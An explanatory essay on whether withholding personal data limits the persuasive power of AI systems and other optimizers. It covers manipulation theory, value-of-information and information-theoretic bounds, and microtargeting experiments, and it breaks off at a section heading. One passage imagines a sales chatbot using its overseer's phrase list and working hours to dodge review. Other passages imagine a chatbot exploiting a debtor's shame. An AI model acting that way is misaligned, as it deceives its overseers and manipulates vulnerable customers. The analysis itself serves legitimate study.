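# Restricting information about people as a way to limit the power of AI systems and other optimizers

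## What does it mean to limit an optimizer by limiting what it knows about people?

Advertisers, lenders, political campaigns and AI systems all influence what people choose, partly by using information about them. One proposed way to limit this influence is to limit that information. A law can forbid companies to collect it, a technical method can make it less precise, and developers can try to build AI systems that never learn certain things about humans. The idea has roots in privacy law, political philosophy and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Whether it works depends on how much each piece of information adds to what the company, campaign or system could do without it.

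A lender might use a chatbot to sell personal loans. If the lender has nothing on file about a customer, the chatbot can still quote the monthly payment before the total cost, mention that the rate expires on Friday, and answer her objections as she raises them. Another customer has a file that lists two overdue credit cards and a rent payment due on the first of the month. It also includes last month's chat, in which he wrote that he dreaded asking his brother for money again. The chatbot can contact him on the 29th, offer exactly the sum he owes, and add that nobody in the family needs to know. The second conversation is probably worse, but the Friday deadline and the low monthly payment work on him too, so the file accounts for only part of the chatbot's influence on him, and possibly a small part.

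### Optimizers and their power

An optimizer is anything that searches for actions that score well on a goal, which in the loan example is the number of loans sold. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because the person who designed it did the searching. A sales chatbot might not be one either. Its developers may have trained it on records of which replies led to a signed contract, and it may now produce such replies without searching. Whether the chatbot itself searches makes little difference to the customer, so the broad definition counts the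 lender, the training process and the chatbot together as one optimizer.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a general measure of how powerful an optimizer is. The measure is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the share of all possible outcomes that serve the optimizer's goal at least as well as the outcome it achieved. An outcome that only one in 1,024 possibilities would match or beat represents 10 bits of optimization. A later post, *How to measure optimisation power*, objects that this captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. A system whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better would be nothing to fear.

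An optimizer's power here is how far it can move outcomes toward its goal when those outcomes depend on people's choices. Suppose a chatbot is selling a loan, and 4 in every 100 customers would take it with no sales pitch. With the best pitch that doesn't use a file on the customer, 7 would take it, and with the best pitch that does, 9 would. The chatbot's power is then 5 extra loans per 100 customers, and 2 of those come from using the file. Those 2 are the value of the information, which is the difference between the optimizer's best result with the information and its best result without it. Using a file in this way is called personalization, or microtargeting when a political campaign does it.

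A loan customer mostly reacts, but in a negotiation or a war the other side also makes plans. Success then takes strategic capability, the ability to get one's way against or among other agents by anticipating what they will do. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Cicero, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and compete for territory. Cicero predicted the other players' intentions and fitted its messages to those predictions. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 humans, who learned only afterwards that they had been playing a machine.

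### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence on what someone believes or chooses, whether or not it is deliberate. Burtell and Woodside therefore leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion. They cite the example of LaMDA, a Google language model. In 2022, conversations with it convinced one of the company's engineers that it was sentient, although nobody at Google had wanted that result.

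Manipulation is harder to define. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the most influential account of its online form, defines it as hidden influence, meaning that the target does not see how someone is steering the decision and the manipulator intends to keep it that way. The paper distinguishes this from persuasion and coercion. A car dealer who wants her staff to work late can argue that long summer evenings bring more buyers and so more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion because they appeal openly to the staff's own judgement. If she threatens to fire them, she coerces them by leaving them only one acceptable option, but they still understand what she is doing.

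On this account, people can manipulate someone into a decision he agrees is better. Suppose a man is trying not to drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they are tempting him but not manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing he will come across them, and he decides to stay sober, they have manipulated him, even though he would agree that this was the better decision.

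Hiddenness is the only strict requirement. Susser and colleagues add that manipulative practices usually exploit some vulnerability and target particular people, and that closer targeting makes them more effective and more worrying. Nobody can exploit a vulnerability without knowing something about it, but some of that knowledge is available to everyone. The same article describes the biases documented by psychologists, such as giving weight to irrelevant numbers, as "widespread and predictable".

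Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, a father openly manipulates his daughter by telling her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. In another, an online marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her plans. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be successfully hidden, whether a salesman manipulated a customer would depend on whether the customer saw through the trick. Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants.

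Susser and colleagues argue that an open guilt trip is coercion rather than manipulation if the target cannot resist it, and that if she can resist but does not, she was simply moved by bad reasons. I doubt many readers will accept this for nagging or peer pressure. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disagrees with them because people commonly count such tactics as manipulation and can hardly fail to notice them. The entry also describes rival theories on which manipulation is a kind of trickery or a kind of pressure.

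The disagreement affects which remedies make sense. If manipulation must be hidden, the lender could end it by telling the man why this offer reached him on the 29th. On Klenk's view, the explanation would change little, because the lender would still be using whatever sells. A trained system may also manipulate without anyone intending to hide anything, as when a chatbot rewarded for signed contracts exploits a customer's shame. A looser definition of manipulation, as influence that works by exploiting a weakness or by hiding what it does, avoids the question of intent.

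### What can be withheld

Individual data are facts about one person, such as age, purchases, debts or past chats. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". Facebook denied offering tools to target advertisements based on these emotions. Susser and colleagues judge that such targeting, if it happened, was undoubtedly manipulative.

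Population knowledge is knowledge of how people in general behave, and using it doesn't require a file on the person it is used on. For example, Uber has told drivers who were trying to log off that they were $10 away from making $330. The figure comes from the driver's own account, but the message works because people in general dislike stopping short of a goal, even an arbitrary one. Susser and colleagues do not count this as manipulation, because it is neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly set the target to match the bills a driver had coming due. Withholding information about those bills from Uber would prevent the second practice but would not affect the first.

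An AI system may also have information about its particular overseers, the people or processes that judge, train or correct it. Suppose a compliance officer at the lender reads a sample of chats every weekday and searches them for a list of forbidden phrases. A chatbot with access to her list and working hours could avoid the phrases and sell most aggressively on Saturdays. A rule that protected only customers' data would not prevent this.

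A system can also learn about people from feedback, the information it gets while acting on them. When the stranger in the chat window mentions that her car has broken down, the chatbot can use that fact in the rest of the conversation. Websites use feedback when they show different visitors different versions of a page and keep the one that sells best. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whose work Susser and colleagues draw on, describes "disclosure ratcheting", in which a firm nudges people into revealing more than they intended and uses the answers to improve the next nudge. Feedback is hard to withhold because a chatbot that could not take in the customer's replies would be useless. A rule can more easily stop the lender from keeping those replies afterwards.

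### Where the idea comes from

In law, the central principle is data minimization, the rule that an organisation may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets out this rule, requiring personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to identify the minimum they need and hold only that much.

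The limit therefore depends on the purpose. Data minimization does not stop a lender from checking a man's debts to decide whether he can repay. Using the same records to time a sales message falls under a related principle, purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b), which requires an organisation to specify its purposes and not process the data further in ways incompatible with them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Principles of Data Protection* that further processing for statistical purposes does not count as incompatible if it meets the regulation's conditions. So the law restricts data about individuals much more tightly than the knowledge about populations that statisticians can draw from it.

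Some writers on privacy make a bolder claim, that data about people is itself a form of power. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) writes in *Why Democracy Needs Privacy*, "The more someone knows about us, the more they can influence us." In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff describes how Google began using its search logs in 2001 to match advertisements to users, and argues that predictions of behaviour grow more powerful as more data goes into them. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. This is good evidence that advertisers would pay for the service, but weaker evidence of how much the data changed what users did, because an advertiser can profit from finding people who were about to buy anyway.

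Véliz also points out that companies rarely use data on an individual basis, so she calls privacy collective as well as personal. Limiting the data a company holds about a person may therefore not fully protect her, since the company can still learn how to approach her from other people's data.

In AI safety, the concern extends to systems that might act against their supervisors. A human model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people think, approve of or do. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more work on safe systems without human models.

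### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim behind all these proposals is that less information about people always means less power over them. The weak form is only that withholding information helps in some settings.

A single good experiment could refute the strong claim. Researchers would give the same persuader the file in one condition and withhold it in the other, have the persuader do its best in both, and compare the results. If a large trial found no difference, the file added little or nothing in that setting. Comparing a personalized message with no message would be inadequate, because the effects of the Friday deadline would be attributed to the file. Comparing a personalized message with a poor generic one would also be inadequate.

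Even if there were a difference in such a trial, a real restriction might not work, because the lender could guess the man's debts from his postcode or ask him. Records of sales, prices or fraud after a law or a company cut off a source of data are more direct evidence of whether restrictions work, though other things usually change at the same time.

One favourable case is enough to establish the weak claim, but it becomes useful when it specifies which settings and which information it covers. One condition that may matter is heterogeneity, meaning that people respond differently to the same message, price or move. A customer's file may help a chatbot a great deal in choosing a pitch if the best pitch for one customer drives another away, but it cannot help with that choice if the same pitch works best on everybody. The kind of information also matters. A trial with customers' files, however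 well run, cannot measure what an AI system would gain from knowing the compliance officer's habits.

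## How does information about a person turn into power over that person?

A fact about a customer is useful to a lender only if it changes what the lender does. Decision theory turns this into a formula for the value of a piece of information, which also shows when an optimizer would be worse off without that information.

### What a signal is worth

A signal is anything an optimizer learns about a person before acting on her, such as a line in a file, a postcode or a reply in a chat. Without a signal, the optimizer has to treat everyone alike, and it does best with the single action that has the highest average result. With a signal, it can choose the best action for each thing the signal might show. The value of the information is the difference:

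value = average over *s* of [ max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*, *s*) ] − max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*)

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the signal, and *u* is the payoff, or how far the outcome moves toward the optimizer's goal. E stands for the expected, or average, payoff. De Lara and Gossner (2019) define the value of information this way in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, as economists usually do. This value can't be negative, because an optimizer can always ignore a signal and do what it would have done anyway.

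A hypothetical lender has two messages for its customers. Message A stresses the low monthly payment, and message B promises the money by tomorrow. Among the customers, 60% are type 1, who worry about monthly bills, and 40% are type 2, who need cash at once. The table shows how many points each message adds to each type's willingness to borrow, on a 100-point scale.

| | Type 1 (60%) | Type 2 (40%) | Average |
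|---|---|---|---|
| Message A to everyone | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Message B to everyone | 5 | 8 | 6.2 |
| The better message for each type | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

A lender that knows nothing about individual customers sends A to everyone and gets 7.6 points. Knowing every customer's type would raise its score to 9.2, so perfect information is worth 1.6 points.

Real signals are rarely perfect. Suppose the lender guesses each customer's type from her postcode and is right 75% of the time for both types. Customers then get the better message for their type three times out of four, so type 1 customers move 8.75 points on average and type 2 customers move 7. The overall average is 8.05, so the guess adds 0.45 points, a little over a quarter of what certainty would add.

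If the lender always acts on a guess that is right with probability *q*, it gets 4.6 + 4.6*q* points. This matches the 7.6 points it gets from sending A to everyone only when *q* is about 0.65. A guess that is right between 50% and about 65% of the time therefore adds nothing, and the lender should keep sending A to everyone.

A lender that trusted a 60% guess would do worse, scoring 7.36 points. So the rule that information never hurts the optimizer assumes the optimizer knows how reliable its signals are. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) cites a study by Smith and colleagues in which machine-learning methods for targeting did anywhere from 31% worse to 15% better than the best uniform policy, depending on the data.

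### Which differences between people matter

In the example, type 1 customers respond more strongly to message A than type 2 customers do, and the two types also have different best messages. The file is useful for choosing between A and B only because the best messages differ. If B moved type 2 by 3 points instead of 8, A would be the better message for both types. Knowing a customer's type would then not help in choosing a message, even though type 1 would still respond to A two and a half times as strongly as type 2 does.

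This changes if the lender can also send nothing. Suppose sending any message takes 5 points off the lender's gain. Message A then gains 5 points on each type 1 customer and loses 1 on each type 2, so a lender with files would skip type 2 customers and raise its average from 2.6 to 3.0. The best action again differs between people, since for some it is to send nothing. A file can therefore help an advertiser decide whom to contact even when it can't help decide what to say.

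Shchetkina and Berman illustrate the condition with two imaginary shops. Each sends customers one of two texts, "sale ends today" or a warning that only a few items are left. The warning's advantage shrinks as customers' income rises, at the same rate in both shops. In one shop, average spending is 24.5 after the sale text and 26.5 after the warning, but the richest customers spend more after the sale text, so matching texts to customers raises the average to 26.9. In the other shop, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, a gap so large that the warning works better at practically every income level and personalization gains nothing.

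They then derive a general formula for two messages, assuming that individual responses follow a normal distribution:

gain = *τ* φ(*d*/*τ*) − *d* [1 − Φ(*d*/*τ*)], where *τ* = *σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*))

In this formula, *d* is the gap between the two messages' average results, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. *σ* is the spread of responses to a single message, and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's responses to the two messages. *τ*, calculated from *σ* and *ρ*, is the spread of the difference between a person's responses to the two messages, which is the difference that matters for targeting.

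If the people who respond well to one message are exactly those who respond well to the other, *ρ* is 1, *τ* is 0 and there is no gain, however much people differ. With *σ* = 10 and equal averages, the gain is 5.6 when the responses are unrelated and 1.8 when *ρ* is 0.9. If one message's average is instead 5 points higher, the 1.8 falls to about 0.3. Measuring these quantities for a use such as political advertising requires experiments.

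Shchetkina and Berman tested their model on two large trials of text messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccine. One trial compared 22 messages among about 690,000 Walmart customers, and the other compared 19 among about 75,000 patients of two American health systems. Matching messages to people improved on the best single message by 4% in the Walmart trial and by 18% in the health systems. Most of the difference came from the variation in responses that the data could reveal. The health systems had 22 facts about each patient, including past flu vaccinations, while the Walmart data had 12. (The optimizer here wanted people vaccinated, a reminder that a gain for the optimizer need not harm the person.)

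The calculations also showed that reducing the correlation between messages by 1% would have increased the gain more than raising the variation within each message by 1% would. So an optimizer can make the same file more useful by writing messages that differ more in whom they appeal to. But in some simulations, adding messages eventually reduced the gain from personalization, because a larger set was more likely to include one outstanding message that was hard to beat by personalizing.

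### Thresholds, and what deleting one field does

The 65% threshold arises because the lender already prefers one message before it sees the signal. Message B becomes the better choice only when the chance that a customer is type 2 exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. A signal that raises the lender's estimate from 40% to 50% therefore doesn't change which message it sends. De Lara and Gossner prove more generally that information has no value exactly when an action that was best beforehand is still best after every possible signal.

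An optimizer is less sensitive to data when it has an action available that works fairly well on everybody. In one example, the first action yields 3 in one state of the world and 0 in the other, the second yields 0 and 2.5, and a compromise yields 2 in both. At even odds, the compromise has the highest expected value, and data would change the optimizer's choice only by moving the probability of the second state below one third or above four fifths.

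Information helps an optimizer most when its best options would otherwise score equally. If 5/9 of the lender's customers were type 2, messages A and B would tie at 6.67 points, and any guess about a customer's type that was better than a coin toss would help. A guess with 60% accuracy, which was useless before, would add 0.44 points, about as much as a guess with 75% accuracy added in the original population.

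The threshold also depends on the lender choosing from a short list of options. If the lender sets a loan amount or an interest rate instead, a slight change in its beliefs slightly changes the offer. De Lara and Gossner show that the value of information then grows roughly with the square of the change in beliefs, so weak signals are worth little but usually more than nothing. A chatbot that composes each sentence for a particular customer is probably closer to a lender setting a rate than to one choosing between two standard letters.

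Thresholds make it hard to predict what deleting one data field will do. Suppose the lender has several fields, each of which identifies a customer's type correctly 65% of the time, with independent errors. In the original population, one field adds nothing to the lender's score. Two add 0.31 points, because when both indicate type 2, the lender has enough evidence to switch to message B. A third adds only 0.002 points, but a fourth adds about 0.2, bringing the total to 0.52.

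Deleting one of the lender's three fields would have almost no effect, while deleting two would remove the entire benefit. A regulator who tested only the deletion of one field might therefore conclude that such fields don't matter.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call two signals substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements when each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture condenses) are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close.

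*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes two extreme cases of combining experts' information. In one, two experts receive the same piece of information, so the second adds nothing. In the other, each expert's information is worthless by itself but valuable when combined.

A customer's payday and the date her rent is due could work like this for the lender. The lender needs both dates to tell whether she will run short before her wages arrive, so a rule against holding one of them would be enough to protect her. Her debts and her credit score are more likely to be substitutes, and a rule against holding one of them would achieve little. Chen and Waggoner also found that, apart from trivial cases, there are generally no signals that are substitutes in every decision. For example, a field that duplicates another for approving loans may not duplicate it for timing a sales message.

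### One bit of control for one bit of information

To apply the value formula, a regulator would need to know every action open to an optimizer and its effect on every type of person. Nobody knows this about a real advertiser. A limit that depended only on how much the optimizer learns would be more practical.

Mutual information measures this amount as the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing, such as a customer's type, from seeing another, such as her postcode. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information. The uncertainty is called entropy, and it is zero when the outcome is certain.

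In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit of this kind for a controller acting on a physical system. Information about the system's state can raise the maximum entropy the controller is able to remove from the system, but by at most one bit for each bit of mutual information between the controller's state and the system's.

Their example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch achieves nothing, because flipping an unknown position leaves it unknown. A controller that can see it gains one bit of information and can always set the switch to 0, which removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong a quarter of the time, it gains only 0.19 bits of information and removes 0.19 bits of entropy. But if the controller had a third action that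 forced the switch to 0 from either position, it would need no information.

Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves the limit by treating a controller with a sensor as a collection of blind controllers, one for each sensor reading. Each takes a fixed action, starting from whatever uncertainty the reading has left. That action can't remove more entropy than the most a blind action could remove from any starting point. The only other reduction comes from the readings themselves, and on average it equals the mutual information. The bound on blind actions has to cover every possible starting point because a reading may leave the system in a condition where a blind action is unusually effective.

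*Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, also uses it in reverse to show that a policy must have information about its environment if it reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could.

But entropy measures only how spread out the outcomes are, not whether they harm or benefit anyone. A sales pitch that led every customer to sign would reduce entropy as much as one that led every customer to refuse.

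Entropy can even rise as an optimizer succeeds. When the chatbot in the earlier loan example raised sales from 4 to 9 per 100 customers, the entropy of each customer's decision rose from 0.24 to 0.44 bits, meaning the decision became harder to predict. Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy.

Physicists have linked information to performance more directly in particular systems. In *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, Cao and Feito (2012) describe a device that moves randomly jiggling particles in one direction by switching a force on and off. A controller that sees which way the force would push the particles can increase their flow by at most a constant times the square root of the information it receives. The corresponding limit for the device's power output is proportional to the information itself. They write that there is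 still no general theory connecting information to performance. However, a simple general limit exists for payoffs within a fixed range.

### A ceiling on the gain

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and an optimizer uses its best policy for acting on a signal about each person. That policy can be run in two ways. In the real run, each person gets the action chosen for her own signal. In the scrambled run, the signals are first shuffled among the people, so each person gets an action chosen for someone else's signal. Statisticians call the pattern of people and signals the joint distribution in the real run and the product distribution in the scrambled run.

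In the scrambled run, the signals are unrelated to the people, so the policy can't do better on average than taking the best single action for everyone. The value of the information is therefore at most the difference in average payoff between the two runs. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this difference can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two distributions.

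Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance to √(*D*/2). Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The divergence of the joint distribution from the product distribution is the mutual information *I*, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). So:

value of information ≤ √(*I*/2)

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves this bound for search algorithms that choose which calculation to do next. If payoffs cover a wider range than 0 to 1, the bound grows in proportion. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, compare the joint and product distributions in the same way to bound how much a learning algorithm can overfit its training data. *Predicting the ancestral character changes in a tree is typically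 easier than predicting the root state* (2013) applies the argument to guessing. The chance of a correct guess is at most the chance of the best blind guess plus √(*I*/2).

The ceiling is 0.59 for one bit of information and 0.059 for a hundredth of a bit, so cutting the information a hundredfold cuts the ceiling only tenfold. The lender's payoffs run from 4 to 10, a range of 6 points, so its ceiling is 6√(*I*/2).

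| How often the guess is right | Information (bits) | Ceiling on the gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.18 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 2.53 | 1.14 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 3.48 | 1.60 |

The ceiling is far above the real gain here, mainly because one option already looks clearly better to the lender. When an optimizer is undecided, the gain can almost reach the ceiling. Suppose that half the customers respond only to message A and half only to B, with a payoff of 1 for the right message and 0 for the wrong one. A guess that is right 55.9% of the time contains about a hundredth of a bit of information and raises the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.559, almost as much as the ceiling allows. Perfect knowledge requires a full bit and adds 0.5, so about a hundredth of the information provides more than a tenth of the gain.

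This matters for any plan to protect people by making data less precise. Blurring a signal until it contains 1% of the original information may still leave an undecided optimizer with 12% of its advantage, while a lender that already clearly favours one option would lose all of it.

The bound guarantees that a little information brings only a small average gain, but a lot of information may be worthless. Tuisov shows that choosing the signals with the most information can be arbitrarily worse than choosing the most valuable ones. Suppose that half the lender's customers prefer email to texts, and that one in ten is about to miss a payment. Knowing a customer's preference provides 1 bit, and knowing whether they will miss a payment provides 0.47 bits. But if a mistake about the payment costs the lender 50 times as much as a mistake about the preference, knowing about the payment is worth ten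 times as much. A privacy rule that deleted the field with the most bits would remove the preference and leave the lender with the more valuable information.

Mutual information equals the value of a signal in one special case, when the optimizer's task is to state probabilities and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The two need not be equal for other tasks, such as selling a loan.

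The ceiling is also an average over people. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, criticise mutual information as a measure of leakage for a similar reason. One of their examples, applied to an 80-bit secret, compares two leaks. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing, while the second always reveals the first 11 bits. The first leak has slightly less mutual information with the secret, about 10.2 bits against 11, but it gives an attacker at least a one-in-eight chance of learning the whole secret, compared with about one in 600 billion billion after the second.

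Personal data can be just as uneven. Suppose a flag marks the one customer in a thousand who has begun to lose her memory. The flag contains about a hundredth of a bit on average. If it raises a fraudster's chance of robbing her from zero to one, his average gain over all customers is only 0.001, well below the ceiling, even though she is certain to be robbed. Issa and colleagues propose a different measure, which is never smaller than the mutual information: the largest factor by which a leak could increase the chance of guessing any fact about the secret.

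### What an optimizer can do without individual data

The bound limits only how much the optimizer gains from a signal about the person. It doesn't limit how well the optimizer does without one, which depends on what it knows about people in general. If sending nothing leaves willingness to borrow unchanged, the invented lender gets 7.6 of its maximum 9.2 points by knowing how customers in general respond to two messages. A strict ban on individual data would remove 1.6 points and leave 83% of the lender's effect.

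The lender's power without individual data can also increase. Suppose the lender tests new wordings and finds message C, which moves type 1 by 10 points and type 2 by 9. Sending C to everyone gives 9.6 points, which is more than the lender could get from its old messages with perfect knowledge of every customer. The lender is now more powerful than before, even though files on individuals would no longer help it choose a message, since no customer responds better to A or B. Similarly, a strong chess program can beat a player without any information about that player.

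The value of information can therefore be low either because the optimizer has no effective way to influence people or because it has a method that works on nearly all of them. A trial that compared the chatbot with and without customers' files would find no difference in either case. Telling the two cases apart would require a third group of customers who received no message.

The signal in the bound includes everything the optimizer learns about a person before it acts, including from the person's replies, so a chatbot that starts with no file may have several bits of information about a customer by its tenth message. Cao and Feito explain that when a controller measures a system repeatedly, a new measurement reduces the entropy further only through information that earlier measurements did not provide. By the same reasoning, a file is less useful to the chatbot the more of its contents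 the customer would reveal in conversation anyway.

An early question that is useless by itself may also lead to a useful one. Asking a customer whether she rents her home may not change the chatbot's pitch, but it gives the chatbot a natural reason to ask when the rent is due. Tuisov makes a similar point about search algorithms, where a calculation can look worthless if each step is judged separately, because its value lies in the further calculations it makes possible.

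## How much does personal data add to a political message?

Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, made the best-known attempt to turn personal data into votes. The firm reportedly used data gathered covertly from more than 50 million Facebook users (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). Its method was to infer people's personalities from what they did online and write messages to suit them. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised its success at moving voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

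The first half of the method, judging personality from personal data, was feasible. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, cite a study in which a computer that had seen 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. There is much less evidence that the messages changed votes. The firm closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. A committee of the British Parliament concluded in 2019 that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices was "more invasive than obviously false information", but this doesn't show that the targeting changed votes. Simchon and colleagues are worried about microtargeting, but they think the firm most likely exaggerated and that its real impact is hard to establish. Researchers have since run experiments with other messages to measure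 how much matching them to personality adds.

### How much voters differ in their response

Personal data can help a campaign choose between messages only if different people respond best to different ones. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, measured how much responses vary. They ran 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans in 29 separate weeks between March and election day in 2016. Participants saw either real presidential campaign advertisements, of which 49 were tested, or a car insurance advertisement for comparison. On average, a political advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even with this much data.

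A small average effect can result from large effects that cancel out, as when an advertisement wins over Democrats but repels Republicans. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of this. They estimated that the true effects on voting intention had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Most effects should therefore lie within 4 points of the average, so even a campaign that always found the best pairing of advertisement and audience would rarely move voting intentions by more than about 5 points.

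Personal data would account for only part of that. The standard deviation was about 2 points whether or not the researchers divided viewers by party and by how closely contested their state was, which suggests that most of the differences were between advertisements. A campaign can find its best advertisement and show it to everyone without using personal data.

Targeting had somewhat more potential to affect favourability. The standard deviation for favourability rose from 0.07 to 0.15 points when the researchers divided viewers into groups. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans did not respond more to pro-Republican advertisements.

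Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality or moral values, so they could not rule out that the effects of advertisements differ more by those traits. They also tested one extra advertisement in a race where hundreds of thousands had already aired, and an entire campaign may have a larger effect. They still advise campaigns to think carefully before paying for targeting.

### A targeted campaign against the best single advertisement

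Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested targeting directly, as MIT News reports in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In 2022 they made video advertisements for a bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, and for a universal basic income. They first tested the videos on more than 23,000 people, each of whom saw one video or, in the control group, only basic information about the policy. They then used a machine-learning model to predict from the results which video would work best on which kind of person.

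They then recruited more than 5,000 new people and divided them into four groups. The first was again a control, the second saw the video that had done best overall, the third saw a random video, and the fourth saw videos the model picked for each person using one to four personal characteristics. Comparing the fourth group with the second comes close to an ideal measurement of the value of information.

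Targeting videos by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best video. Adding ideology, age or moral values brought no further gain. David Rand, one of the researchers, called the result "clearly not mind control". The 70% is relative to a modest effect. If the best video raised support by 3 points, a 70% improvement would make that about 5 points.

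The gain also differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller still in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. So the 70% figure comes from one favourable setting, and a campaign could not count on it for its own issue without testing first.

Most of the knowledge came from those tests. The model needed one fact about the person watching, and the responses of 23,000 strangers to make use of it. A rule that hid voters' ages and moral values from this campaign would not have reduced its gain, but one that hid their party might have eliminated it if the campaign had no other characteristic to use instead.

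### Messages written by GPT-4

Cambridge Analytica's idea required more versions of a message than people could easily write, but language models can write them easily. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts recruited 8,587 people and had GPT-4, then the strongest public model, write to them about one of four political issues. Some participants received the best message GPT-4 could write with no information about the reader. Others received a message tailored to between one and nine facts they had given about themselves, such as age, education, religion and party. A third group received messages tailored to false facts. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

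| Issue | Untailored | Tailored | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average the untailored messages did best, though their 1.4-point lead over the tailored ones could be due to chance. On China and NATO, tailored messages did significantly worse than untailored ones. On digital privacy, using true rather than false details about the reader made no difference.

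Information can worsen an optimizer's results when the optimizer has no way to check how reliable it is. GPT-4 wrote from a list of attributes, without anything like Tappin and colleagues' 23,000 test results to guide it. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have misjudged what members of each group believe. They also suspect that training on people's ratings of its answers had reduced each group to its most common opinion, so the messages read like stereotypes. Another explanation they offer is that the strongest arguments are about the issue and work on nearly everyone.

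The tailoring was also slight. Readers of tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of untailored ones to say that the message would appeal to someone somewhat similar to themselves. The researchers expected better models or prompts to get more out of the same data, and called their result a lower bound. But a better model also writes better untailored messages, so the gain from personal data could shrink as easily as grow. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures are best read as a record of what an older model did.

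*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two similar experiments from May 2024, again with GPT-4. One was on immigration (1,862 people) and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Some participants received a generic message and some a tailored one, while two further groups talked with the model instead. All the treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. Tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, although the researchers had predicted they would be.

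The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. If a generic message moves opinion by 2.5 points, a 70% improvement would add 1.75 points, which they could easily have missed. The finding therefore rules out a large absolute gain from tailoring but is compatible with the relative gain that Tappin and colleagues measured.

### The case for matching personality

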